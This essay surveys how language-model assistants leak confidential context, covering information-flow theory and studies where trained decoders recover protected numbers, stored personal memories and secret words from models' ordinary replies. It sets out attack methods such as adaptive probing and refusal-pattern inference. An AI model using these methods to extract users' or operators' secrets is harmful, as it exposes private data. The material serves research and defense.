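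When the secret is a fixed fact, such as how to make a nerve agent, a user may offer a guess and ask whether it is right. A model that corrects wrong guesses but refuses to comment on right ones confirms the right ones. The Model Spec lets the assistant translate or proofread dangerous text that the user supplies, but not correct the instructions or fill in missing parts. The assistant can therefore treat working and non-working instructions the same way.

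The topic has to be off limits before there is anything to hide. If a company's assistant denies merger rumors every month until October and then stops commenting, journalists will notice. The company must therefore give up denying false rumors, perhaps for years, to protect a merger that may never happen. The topic may also have to be broad, because answers about next year's hiring or office leases can reveal something about a merger.

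If people applied the rule strictly, they couldn't answer even "What did you do today?", since one possible answer is that they stole a car. The essay therefore suggests weighing pros and cons, and sometimes refusing at random. Its example is someone who robs banks on 1% of days. This person could refuse to discuss those days and enough innocent ones to bring the total to 2% or 10%. But a refusal would then raise the probability of a robbery that day from 1% to 50% or 10%, respectively. To keep the probability at 1%, the robber would have to refuse every day.

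Lying avoids the suspicion that a refusal can cause, but Mahon observes in *Secrets vs. Lies* that most people think lying is generally wrong and keeping secrets is generally permissible. The essay rejects lying so that others can rely on what its author does say. The same reason applies to an assistant that many people consult. If its users know that it lies to protect secrets, they have reason to doubt its answer to any question that might involve one, and they often can't tell which questions those are.

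### The same words for every refusal

An operator might tell a model to answer "I can't discuss that" whenever a question touches on confidential information. Fixed wording prevents leaks through tone or detail, but refusals can still reveal information because whether the model refuses may depend on the secret. To prevent this, the probability of refusal for each question and conversation history must be the same whatever the secret is.

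Suppose a model's context includes a memo about the company's plan to buy a firm called Northfield. A journalist asks what the model knows about Northfield. The model recognizes from the memo that the subject is confidential and refuses to answer. Without the memo, it would have said that it had no information about the firm. The journalist can therefore try a list of likely targets and see which name produces a refusal. The model followed a topic rule, but it used the secret to decide that the rule covered Northfield.

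Small differences in refusal rates matter if the journalist can ask repeatedly. Suppose the assistant refuses a question 95% of the time if there is a merger and 80% of the time if there is not. One refusal raises a prior probability of a merger of 0.5 only to about 0.54. Twenty refusals in a row, in separate conversations, raise it to about 0.97.

Written rules don't guarantee that a model will behave consistently. *SpecEval (2025)* cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the company's specification prohibited this. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' approval and disapproval of answers. People have trouble with consistency too. In a later addition to the essay on refusing, the author admits to sometimes telling the truth in the heat of the moment, and calls following through the most important part of the policy.

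A filter that reads the model's draft and blocks it if it contains the secret also breaks the rule. If the secret is a four-digit PIN, a user can ask the assistant to repeat four-digit numbers one at a time, and the filter will block only the real PIN.

To satisfy the rule, the operator can let a separate program decide when to refuse, and give it the user's questions and the earlier replies but not the secret. Its refusals would then be simulatable. But this program has no basis for treating Northfield differently from other companies, so it must either refuse questions about every company or pass them all to the model, whose answers would then have to be safe.

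## Quantitative information flow: measuring how much is revealed

Few assistants refuse at exactly the same rate whatever the secret is, and even a slight difference violates noninterference. A login screen also violates it, just as a screen that displays the PIN does. Quantitative information flow measures how much an output reveals, usually in bits, so that an operator can allow a small leak and forbid a large one. The difficulty is finding a measure for which a small number means the secret is safe.

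### Channels and vulnerability

A *channel* is a table with a row for each possible secret *x* and a column for each possible output *r*. The entry *P*(*r* | *x*) is the probability of output *r* when the secret is *x*, so each row sums to 1. For a language model with a secret in its context, each prompt has its own channel, whose rows are the distributions *M*(*p*, *c*[*x*]). For a secret in a training record, the rows can be the distributions over weights that training produces. If all the rows are identical, the system satisfies noninterference.

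Write π(*x*) for the prior probability of *x*. The *vulnerability* of the secret is the probability that an observer names it correctly in one try. Before any output, the best guess is the likeliest value, so

*V*(X) = max<sub>*x*</sub> π(*x*)

After seeing *r*, the observer should name the secret with the largest value of π(*x*) *P*(*r* | *x*). Averaged over all outputs, the probability of a correct guess is

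*V*(X | *R*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> π(*x*) *P*(*r* | *x*)

*Min-entropy leakage* is log₂ of the ratio *V*(X | *R*) / *V*(X). A leak of one bit doubles the observer's chance of guessing X in one try, and a leak of three bits multiplies it by eight.

The two screens leak different amounts under these definitions. Suppose the PIN is a random four-digit number and someone tries 4821 on the login screen. Before the try, an observer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN. Afterwards the chance is 2 in 10,000 on average, because the observer knows the PIN if the screen accepts 4821 and has a 1 in 9,999 chance of guessing it if the screen rejects 4821. The chance doubles, so the login screen leaks one bit. A screen that displays the PIN raises the chance to 1, a leak of about 13.3 bits.

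### Smith's two programs

Until 2009, most researchers measured leaks with Shannon entropy, the average surprise of a secret:

*H*(X) = −Σ<sub>*x*</sub> π(*x*) log₂ π(*x*)

*Shannon leakage* is *H*(X) minus the average entropy left after the observer sees the output. It equals the mutual information between the secret and the output. For deterministic programs, it is zero exactly when the program satisfies noninterference, but this does not show that nonzero values mean anything for security.

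Geoffrey Smith argued in 2009 that they often do not, with a pair of programs that Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) works through the pair for a secret that is a random 64-bit number:

- Program A outputs the secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1.
- Program B outputs the last nine bits of the secret.

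| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret from the output | about 1/8 | 1/2<sup>55</sup> |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

Program B is slightly worse by Shannon's measure, but an observer learns the entire secret from program A one time in eight and has almost no chance of guessing it from program B. Program A's Shannon leakage is low because it is an average over two cases. One time in eight, the output reveals all 64 bits, which contributes 8 bits to the average. The rest of the time, it reveals only that the secret is not a multiple of 8, which contributes 0.17 bits.

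Smith objects that the remaining uncertainty, about 56 bits for program A, gives no useful guarantee about guessing. It does imply that an observer who keeps guessing until right will need more than 10<sup>16</sup> tries on average, but that average is compatible with a one-in-eight chance of being right on the first try. Fano's inequality converts the remaining Shannon entropy into a minimum probability of a wrong guess, but this minimum is often far below the true probability. For a program that outputs the last five bits of a random 32-bit number, the minimum is 81%, while the true probability is above 99.999999%. The inequality can't be tightened in general, because for program A the minimum is already close to the true probability of error, 7/8.

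Shannon entropy describes an observer who can ask whether the secret belongs to some set. In *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) interpret it as roughly the number of these yes-or-no questions needed to find the secret. Someone trying to log in can't ask whether a password is in the first half of the dictionary. The relevant measure for that person is the chance of a correct guess, which min-entropy leakage gives directly.

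### The secret digit over many answers

The assistant that protects a random digit, and answers only with the other nine, leaks little in one answer. Whatever it says, nine candidates remain, so the vulnerability rises from 1/10 to 1/9. The leak is log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits. (Shannon leakage happens to be the same here, because the remaining candidates are always equally likely.)

Now suppose the user asks *k* times, with *k* at most 9. There are 10<sup>*k*</sup> possible transcripts, and each leaves out at least one digit. If the secret is a digit that the transcript leaves out, the transcript has probability (1/9)<sup>*k*</sup>. The vulnerability is therefore

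*V*(X | *R*₁, …, *R*<sub>*k*</sub>) = 10<sup>*k*</sup> × (1/10) × (1/9)<sup>*k*</sup> = (1/10)(10/9)<sup>*k*</sup>

From the tenth answer on, the formula gives too high a figure, because some of the transcripts it counts contain all ten digits and so can't occur. Leaving those out gives the last two rows of this table:

| Answers | Chance of guessing the digit | Total leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.15 bits |
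| 5 | 0.17 | 0.76 bits |
| 9 | 0.26 | 1.37 bits |
| 20 | 0.65 | 2.69 bits |
| 50 | 0.99 | 3.30 bits |

A limit on the leak per answer therefore doesn't limit the total leak unless the number of answers is also limited. Suppose an operator promises to leak at most 0.15 bits per answer about a four-digit PIN. The permitted factor after *k* answers is (10/9)<sup>*k*</sup>, which exceeds 10,000 at the 88th answer. From then on, the observer could know the PIN without the operator having broken the promise. For a random 128-bit key, this point comes after about 840 answers. To keep the total over 1,000 answers below 3 bits, the operator would have to limit each answer to 0.003 bits. Limiting the number of questions per user doesn't limit the total leak if several users combine their answers.

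Adding up the leaks from each try gives a safe upper limit on the total, but that limit can be very loose. A login screen leaks one bit per try, so the sum for ten tries is ten bits, enough to raise an observer's chance of guessing the PIN to about 1 in 10. But ten wrong guesses rule out only ten numbers. Including the cases where one of the ten is right, the observer's chance rises to 11 in 10,000, a leak of about 3.5 bits.

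*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a limit on the expected amount of impermissible information that a language model leaks across several answers.

### Observers with other goals

Vulnerability assumes that the observer has one guess and gains only by naming the secret exactly. Smith shows the limits of this assumption with a third program, C, which outputs all of the 64-bit secret except its last three bits. The observer can then guess the secret with probability 1/8, so by this measure programs A and C leak almost exactly the same amount. But an observer with eight guesses is certain to find the secret after program C and would still usually fail after program A. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, program A might be worse, because its observer knows when the output is the secret and can otherwise avoid guessing.

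*g-leakage* handles such cases by stating what the observer wants. A *gain function* *g*(*w*, *x*) gives the value to the observer of taking action *w* when the secret is *x*. The *g*-vulnerability is the expected gain from the best action:

*V*<sub>*g*</sub>(X) = max<sub>*w*</sub> Σ<sub>*x*</sub> π(*x*) *g*(*w*, *x*)

As before, one averages this over the outputs, then takes log₂ of the ratio of the value after observing the output to the value beforehand. If the gain is 1 for guessing the secret correctly and 0 otherwise, the result is min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions describe an observer who wants part of the secret, an approximate value or a property of it, or who has several guesses.

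Suppose an observer gains 1 for naming the secret digit, gains nothing for naming a wrong digit, and keeps 0.2 for walking away. With no information, the observer walks away. After five answers at least five candidates remain, so no guess is worth more than 0.2 and the *g*-leakage is still zero, although the min-entropy leakage is 0.76 bits. Guessing is better than walking away only when at most four candidates remain.

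A leak can also look less serious when the observer has a narrower goal. In an election example Smith uses, six people vote for one of two candidates at random, and the system publishes the totals. An observer's chance of guessing all six votes rises from 1/64 to 7/64, a leak of 2.8 bits. If the observer only wants to know how one particular person voted, the chance rises from 0.5 to about 0.66, a leak of 0.39 bits. That voter probably cares about the smaller figure, since someone could put pressure on them without knowing how the others voted.

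A leak's size in bits depends only on the ratio by which it raises an observer's chance of guessing the secret, so leaks of the same size can do very different harm. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, gives an example in which 1,000 users have random 10-bit passwords and a program publishes the password of one user chosen at random. For an observer who wants the whole list, the chance rises from 2<sup>−10,000</sup> to 2<sup>−9,990</sup>. For an observer who wants any one user's password, it rises from 2<sup>−10</sup> to 1. Both leaks are 10 bits, but the first observer still has almost no chance of guessing the list.

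Alvim and colleagues therefore also measure the *difference* between the chances before and after, which is negligible for the whole list and about 0.999 for a single password. Differences can mislead too, because a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is as large as a rise from one in a million to just over 0.3, but the second makes a safe secret vulnerable. An operator who states a limit in bits should also state the starting probability.

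### Limits that hold for every prior

A measure that depends on the prior can miss a leak. Take the assistant that answers questions about next year's hiring and must keep quiet about a merger. Its channel is:

| | "Yes" | "No" | "Too early to say" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| No merger | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Larger of the two | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A sceptical journalist who gives the merger a probability of 0.1 will guess "no merger" whatever the assistant says. The chance of a correct guess stays at 0.9, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. Yet the answer "too early to say" raises the journalist's probability of a merger to 0.14, so the assistant violates noninterference.

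*Capacity* is the largest leakage over all priors. For min-entropy leakage, one finds it by taking the largest entry in each column and adding these up:

capacity = log₂ Σ<sub>*r*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*r* | *x*)

Here the sum is 1.1, so the capacity is about 0.14 bits. The leakage reaches this capacity for a journalist who thinks a merger is as likely as not, since the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The sum is 1 and the capacity is zero only if all the rows are identical, so zero capacity is the same requirement as noninterference. Alvim and colleagues report that this capacity is also an upper limit on *g*-leakage for every prior and every gain function with values between 0 and 1, a result known as the Miracle Theorem.

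Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, derive the same formula for an observer who may want to guess something other than the secret itself, when the designer may not know what. They let *U* be anything that depends on the secret, perhaps with some randomness, and is related to the output only through the secret. *Maximal leakage* is log₂ of the largest factor by which the output can raise the chance of guessing any such *U*.

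The proof that this factor can't exceed the sum of the column maximums is short. Suppose the observer guesses *u* on seeing *r*. The probability that *r* appears and the guess is right is *P*(*u*) *P*(*r* | *u*). *P*(*r* | *u*) is an average of *P*(*r* | *x*) over the secrets that can go with *u*, so it is no larger than the largest entry in the column for *r*. Adding over all outputs gives

Pr[correct guess] ≤ max<sub>*u*</sub> *P*(*u*) × Σ<sub>*r*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*r* | *x*)

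The sceptical journalist shows why *U* must be allowed some randomness. Suppose the directors met late last night, and the journalist wants to know which of ten equally likely explanations is true, one of them being a merger. Without the assistant, any guess is right with probability 0.1. With it, the journalist names the merger after "too early to say" and one of the ordinary explanations after "yes" or "no", and is right with probability 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.11. The chance of a correct guess rises by the full factor of 1.1, even though the journalist's guess would never change if the only question were whether there is a merger.

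Issa and colleagues prove that the figure stays the same if the observer decides what to guess only after seeing the output, has several guesses, or maximizes some other gain. The prior affects it only by determining which secrets are possible. The figure also limits how much the output can raise the probability of a correct guess, to at most 1 minus the inverse of the factor. For one answer from the merger assistant, that limit is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.09.

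If the answers are independent draws for a given secret, their total maximal leakage is at most the sum of their individual leakages. A similar bound holds when the observer chooses each question after reading the earlier answers. In that case, the limit for each answer has to hold after every possible history of questions and answers, because an answer that is harmless on its own may reveal more when combined with earlier ones.

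Dwork argued that some hint can always turn a useful output into a disclosure. Capacity doesn't rule out such disclosures, but it limits how much they reveal. Alvim and colleagues prove that a channel leaks at most its capacity about a secret the system never processed, however that secret is correlated with the channel's input. If a database can report only 16 different average heights, its capacity is at most 4 bits, so an observer who has a hint about Terry Gross and sees the database's output can guess her height correctly at most 16 times as often as with the hint alone.

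The designer controls only the factor by which a leak can multiply an observer's chance of guessing the secret. If one customer in ten chooses 1234 as a PIN, an observer can already guess right 10% of the time, and a three-bit leak could raise that to 80%. The measure also requires that the secret have more than one possible value. The prime factors of 8,633 have only one, so their channel has a single row and its capacity is zero even if the model prints them. Fixed facts cause the same difficulty for noninterference.

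An observer's prior may also be wrong. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argue in *Belief in Information Flow* that measures of uncertainty are then inadequate, and propose measuring how accurate the observer's beliefs become. Suppose there is no merger, but the answer "too early to say" raises a journalist's probability of one from 0.5 to 0.6. The journalist is now less uncertain but further from the truth. A limit that holds for all priors is easier to use for an operator who has to protect a secret from many unknown people, because it doesn't require estimating what each of them believes.

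### What differential privacy implies about leakage

Differential privacy, which limits how much one training record can change the distribution over models, also limits min-entropy leakage. Suppose a record has *v* equally likely values, the observer knows every other record, and δ is 0. For any output *r*, let *x*\* be the likeliest value. Each of the other *v* − 1 values gives *r* a probability of at least e<sup>−ε</sup> *P*(*r* | *x*\*). By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of *x*\* is therefore at most

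1 / (1 + (*v* − 1)e<sup>−ε</sup>) = e<sup>ε</sup> / (*v* − 1 + e<sup>ε</sup>)

Dividing by the prior, 1/*v*, gives the bound that Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, prove for one person's record:

leakage ≤ log₂( *v*e<sup>ε</sup> / (*v* − 1 + e<sup>ε</sup>) )

With ε = 2, this is 2.9 bits for a random four-digit PIN and 0.82 bits for a yes-or-no attribute. The PIN loses more bits but remains much harder to guess than the attribute.

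If all datasets are equally likely, the limit for the whole dataset is this figure times the number of people. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 people, each of whom may or may not be in the data, the algorithm can leak at most 0.07 bits about any one person's presence but up to 70 bits about the dataset. Alvim and colleagues show that some algorithms reach these limits. A model can therefore learn a good deal from its data and still reveal little about each record.

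The converse does not hold, because a system can leak little information on average and still not be differentially private. The secret-digit assistant leaks only 0.15 bits per answer, but it answers 4 with probability 0 if the secret is 4 and 1/9 otherwise. No finite ε allows that ratio unless δ is at least 1/9. According to the abstract of the talk *Quantitative Information Flow Refinement Orders and Application to Differential Privacy*, quantitative information flow considers the expected probability of a successful attack, whereas a single possible attack, however improbable, is enough to break differential privacy.

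### Leaks that are rare but complete

Average leakage can be low even when a system sometimes reveals its whole secret. For example, an assistant might print its secret once in a million answers and otherwise write text that does not depend on it.

| | Random four-digit PIN | Random 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of guessing before | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10<sup>39</sup> |
| Chance of guessing after one answer | 1.01 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
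| Min-entropy leakage | 0.014 bits | 108 bits |
| Shannon leakage | 0.00001 bits | 0.0001 bits |

The same behavior looks harmless for the PIN and catastrophic for the key. Both columns are correct about the odds of guessing. A PIN is so easy to guess by luck that a one-in-a-million disclosure hardly changes those odds. But if a billion customers, each with their own PIN, each receive one answer, the assistant prints about a thousand PINs. Issa and colleagues state that their measure suits a designer who accepts a disclosure if it is improbable enough.

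A designer who does not accept this could consider only the worst output. Smith uses a password checker to show the drawback. Its worst output is "correct", after which the observer knows the password, so a worst-case measure gives the checker the same rating as a program that publishes the password.

*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and coauthors, 2022) avoids the choice between the average and the worst case by measuring the leak of each output separately, as the largest factor by which that output can raise any observer's expected gain. When secrets and outputs are finite in number, this factor for an output *r* is max<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*r* | *x*) / *P*(*r*), where *P*(*r*) is the overall probability of *r*. If the assistant prints a random PIN, the factor is 10<sup>−6</sup>/10<sup>−10</sup>, or 10,000, so that answer leaks 13.3 bits and every ordinary answer leaks none.

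The leak is then a random quantity, and a policy can restrict its distribution. It might require that an answer leak more than one bit with probability at most one in a billion. The assistant above fails because it leaks that much once in a million answers. A login screen needs a looser rule, since a random guess is right once in 10,000 tries and then leaks everything. According to *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025), the measure also obeys rules for combining outputs and for processing them afterwards. However, *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (2024) notes that the prior matters again, because *P*(*r*) depends on how likely each secret is.

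### Outputs too numerous to list

All these formulas sum over every possible output. A model that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can write 10<sup>500</sup> different answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can fill in the columns of its channel. The base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs is an upper limit on maximal leakage, but for these answers it is about 1,660 bits, which is more than enough to reveal any PIN or password.

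The limit becomes useful if the operator restricts the replies the system can give. With three fixed replies to a scheduling request, as in the design by Xu, Fan and colleagues, one reply can leak at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. This holds however the model chooses among them, so the operator doesn't have to understand the model to know it. But *k* replies can form 3<sup>*k*</sup> different sequences, so the operator must also limit the number of requests.

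A tester who has the model's weights can estimate how much its free-text answers to a given prompt leak, provided there are few possible secrets. The tester draws a secret at random, samples an answer, computes how probable that answer would have been under each secret, and records the posterior probability of the most likely secret. The average over many answers estimates *V*(X | *R*) without listing every possible text. If the secret is one of ten digits, this takes ten evaluations of the model per answer, and 10,000 answers put the estimate within about 0.014 of the true value with 95% confidence.

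That is accurate enough for a digit. For a PIN, an error of 0.014 is 140 times the prior probability, so the same guarantee would not rule out a leak of seven bits. A sample of 10,000 answers would probably also miss the assistant that prints its secret one time in a million. Hidden reasoning would make the probabilities hard to compute.

Maximal leakage is harder to estimate for a tester who can only sample answers. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible outputs divided by the probability of the least likely secret. With three fixed replies and a random PIN, that means roughly 30,000 to 300,000 samples, ignoring constants. If the output can be any of 10<sup>500</sup> texts, the estimate is impossible. If the tester does not know the probability of the least likely secret, no number of samples is enough.

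One can still build an observer and measure how well it guesses the secret. Processing an output never increases maximal leakage, so the model's answers leak at least as much as any observer extracts from them.

When Fairoze and colleagues did this for two-digit secrets, which start with 6.64 bits of uncertainty, the remaining uncertainty ranged from 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 6.62 bits for GPT-5.4 nano. A result well below 6.64 bits is evidence of a leak. If the result is close to 6.64 bits, these prompts and this method of guessing found little, but a better observer might find more.

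## What current language models reveal about secrets they are told to keep

Two 2026 studies put a secret in a model's context and tried to recover it from the model's ordinary answers. Fairoze and colleagues, whose study produced the estimates for two-digit secrets, used numbers and personal memories. Holtzman and West used single words. Both studies test noninterference by varying the secret and checking whether an observer can detect the difference from the answers. An observer who reliably does better than chance shows that the answers depend on the secret.

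### The predicate inference game

The game that Fairoze and colleagues define is about a *predicate* φ, a yes-or-no question about the context, such as whether a user's stored memories mention a pregnancy. It has three steps:

1. A referee picks a model *M* and a context *c* at random.
2. The observer sends a permitted prompt *p* and receives an answer drawn from *M*(*p*, *c*). They repeat this *k* times, and the observer can choose each prompt after reading the earlier answers.
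3. The observer guesses whether φ(*c*) is 0 or 1.

From practice on contexts it wrote itself, the observer estimates *P*(*r* | *p*, *b*), the probability of answer *r* to prompt *p* when φ(*c*) = *b*. In the game, it chooses the *b* with the larger product

*P*(*r*₁ | *p*₁, *b*) × … × *P*(*r*<sub>*k*</sub> | *p*<sub>*k*</sub>, *b*)

If both values are equally likely and the answers for each value are independent draws, no strategy wins more often. For a secret digit, the observer compares ten values instead of two.

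The observer must know which model it is observing and what kind of context the model holds. To recover a number, the observer must also know how many digits it has, and the context must single out that number as protected. The observer doesn't need to know the exact wording of the operator's instructions.

### Recovering protected numbers

Fairoze and colleagues tested eight commercial models, two each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They gave each model a random number of one, two, four or eight digits and an instruction not to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then asked for ordinary things, such as a list of random numbers, a recipe or a trivia quiz, and trained small language models, called decoders, to work out the secret from the answers. For most tests they drew 1,000 secrets, collected ten answers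 to each request and set aside a tenth of the secrets for testing.

Decoders recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini. The Opus result required an observer who chose each request based on the digits already guessed, and a fixed set of requests recovered only 44% of the Opus secrets. With eight-digit secrets, the best decoder for Gemini got 41% of individual digits right, against 10% by chance, and always got the first digit. Decoders recovered 99% of one-digit secrets from Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% from GPT-5.4 nano, but did no better than chance on either model when secrets had four or more digits.

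These are the best results over many combinations of requests and decoders, so an observer who had to commit to one combination in advance might do worse. In the two-digit test, every test number had also appeared in training, which is realistic because an observer can practice on all 100 possibilities. The 82% result came from numbers the decoder had not seen in training, so it must have learned a pattern that carries over to new numbers. The practice queries for this attack would cost about $5,000, but the observer pays only once and can use the decoder against anyone who uses the same model.

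In a separate experiment, an active adversary who manipulated the model's requests extracted full Social Security numbers from a simulated personal assistant.

### Suppression

The secret-digit assistant reveals its secret by never saying it, and many of these models do something similar. Fairoze and colleagues measure this *suppression* as

1 − *P*(secret) / 10<sup>−*N*</sup>

where *P*(secret) is the share of the *N*-digit numbers in the model's answers that equal the secret. A value of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and 0 means it writes the secret as often as chance would. Suppose a model avoids one two-digit number completely and otherwise picks uniformly. After 600 numbers, an observer would expect only about 0.2 of the other 99 to be missing, so the secret is usually the only one that has not appeared.

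Across the eight models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95. This correlation mostly reflects the gap between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak, and it doesn't explain the differences among the leaky ones. Opus suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did (0.63 against 0.69) but leaked more.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the instruction. The researchers trained a decoder on answers given under their standard instruction, then used it on answers given under other wordings. This table shows the share of digits it got right for two-digit secrets, where chance is 10%:

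| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One-line request for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% |

For Opus and GPT-5.4, a more forceful instruction made the secret easier to recover. The low scores in the last column could be partly due to a decoder that did not suit that wording, and each figure is based on only ten test secrets. But the casual wordings also produced almost no suppression, which fits the explanation. An operator can't solve the problem by dropping the instruction, because the model might then give the number to anyone who asks.

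The context also contained other numbers of the same length, and the decoder's guesses matched these no more often than chance. That alone does not show that the other numbers were safe, since the decoder was trained to recover the protected one. But the models that leaked also wrote the protected number much less often than the other numbers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it. The models therefore seem to avoid a number because it is marked as secret, not just because it is in the context.

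### Detecting personal memories

Secrets in a real assistant's context are often facts about a person. Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a random selection from 15 memories about one invented user, asked it to do routine writing tasks, and trained a decoder to tell whether a given memory was in the context. The decoder's advantage was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that only looked for explicit mentions. If each memory were equally likely to be present or absent, the decoder would be right 66% of the time and the language model 53%.

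In one email, Opus explained a change in the user's productivity and mentioned four days of leave for a court case, which both observers linked to a stored memory. Another memory recorded that the user had read two books about adoption. Opus did not mention the books in the email, but the decoder correctly inferred that this memory was in the context.

The decoder detected 64% of the memories that were present but also falsely reported 32% of those that were absent. When the researchers limited it to the other observer's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14% of the memories, compared with 8% for the other observer. The experiment covers one user and tests only whether a memory was present, so it shows that stored memories affect unrelated writing but not that a stranger could read them.

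### Stories written around a secret word

A secret can affect what a model writes even when the model makes no special effort to avoid it. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) found that irrelevant details in a prompt influenced the answers of 13 models, an effect it calls semantic leakage. *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that this happens even when the detail concerns someone other than the person the model is writing about. For example, a prompt saying that Henry likes koalas can affect what the model writes about Michael's favorite food.

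Holtzman and West tested whether an instruction to keep a secret prevents this. They gave each of seven models 15 secret words, one at a time, and collected a story for each. The words included objects such as "violin", abstractions such as "patience" and plainer words such as "invoice". They then showed the same model two of its stories and the secret word for one of them, and asked it to pick the matching story. Random guessing would be right half the time.

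| Model | Instruction not to reveal or hint at the word | Instruction to avoid anything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

With the first instruction, most models wrote stories related to the secret word. When the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. With the stronger instruction, most models avoided subjects related to the word, and the reader usually chose the wrong story. An observer who knows this can reverse the reader's choice. For GPT-5.4, the reversed choice would be right 91% of the time, so the stronger instruction made its secret much easier to detect. Only DeepSeek's result was close enough to 50% to be consistent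 with chance.

Sonnet's stories show that avoiding a secret can reveal it. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but when the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

The stronger instruction did make the word harder to name without a list of candidates. With up to 20 guesses, readers named it in 45 of 210 trials under the first instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. A tester who used only this measure would conclude that the stronger instruction worked.

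Each percentage in the table comes from about 420 tests, but these reuse the same 15 stories per model, so they are weaker evidence than independent tests would be. Gemini's 45% could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's result is probably not due to chance, because it also scored below 50% with two other sets of words. Four of the models that leaked scored between 60% and 70% with nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, so part of the effect depends on choosing words with strong associations.

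Larger models leaked more in two model families. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Gemma 3 scored 59% with 4 billion parameters and 83–84% with 12 billion and 27 billion. In most of the study each model read its own stories, so a small model may score low because it is a poor reader. GPT-5.4 scored low despite being a powerful model.

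The kind of writing matters too. Essays revealed little except from Llama, and readers could not match short jokes to secret words at all. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words and a joke about a library for the other four. But without a secret word it told the library joke all 15 times. Anyone who knew this could often tell that Opus had a secret, though not which one. (The prompts with and without a secret also differed in other ways, which might explain the change.)

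### Tests on newer models

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on the routine messages that assistants send to other people, such as hotel bookings and dinner plans. The researchers supplemented an invented user's stored memory with records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The main results cover only tasks that a model could complete without those records. Another language model read each reply and offered up to three guesses about the user. The researchers collected five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them led to the right guess. They then subtracted the leak rate for replies written without the sensitive records.

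These are the results when the instructions told the model not to overshare:

| Model | A reply states the attribute | A reader guesses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

In a typical reply, the model might ask a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, without mentioning diabetes. The instruction reduced such leaks but did not stop them, and letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer did not help consistently. The reader had no practice with the models, so a trained decoder might do better. These leaks come from helpful details that a person can understand, whereas a suppressed number leaves a statistical trace. We therefore can't conclude from these results whether newer models still avoid numbers they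 are protecting.

Chat models that generate images can also leak information about a conversation through those images. *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026) compared images that two such models made from the same requests after neutral and sensitive conversations. A linear classifier could hardly tell the two sets of images apart for BAGEL, but clearly could for OmniGen2, especially when the sensitive conversation was about pregnancy.

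### Defenses

Holtzman and West tried telling models to focus on a different word as a decoy. With Llama, this lowered detection of the real secret from 79% to 51%, but readers could then detect the decoy 71% of the time. The decoy helped less with Opus and DeepSeek and did not work for Sonnet. The defense assumes that the observer doesn't mistake the decoy's absence from other stories for a clue, and nobody has tested it on realistic secrets.

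*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) protects an operator's hidden instructions with a statistical test on each answer. If the answer seems to depend on the instructions, the system discards it and writes a new one from a dummy prompt, much as the simulator in semantic security would. It does not refuse, because a refusal could confirm a user's guess. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attacker who asked ordinary questions reconstructed the instructions with a similarity score of 90.9 out of 100. PromptKeeper reduced this to 85.0, close to the 83.0 that the attacker scored when the model had no instructions. Telling the model to keep its instructions secret gave 89.0. However, the test judges one answer at a time, so it might pass every answer from the secret-digit assistant.

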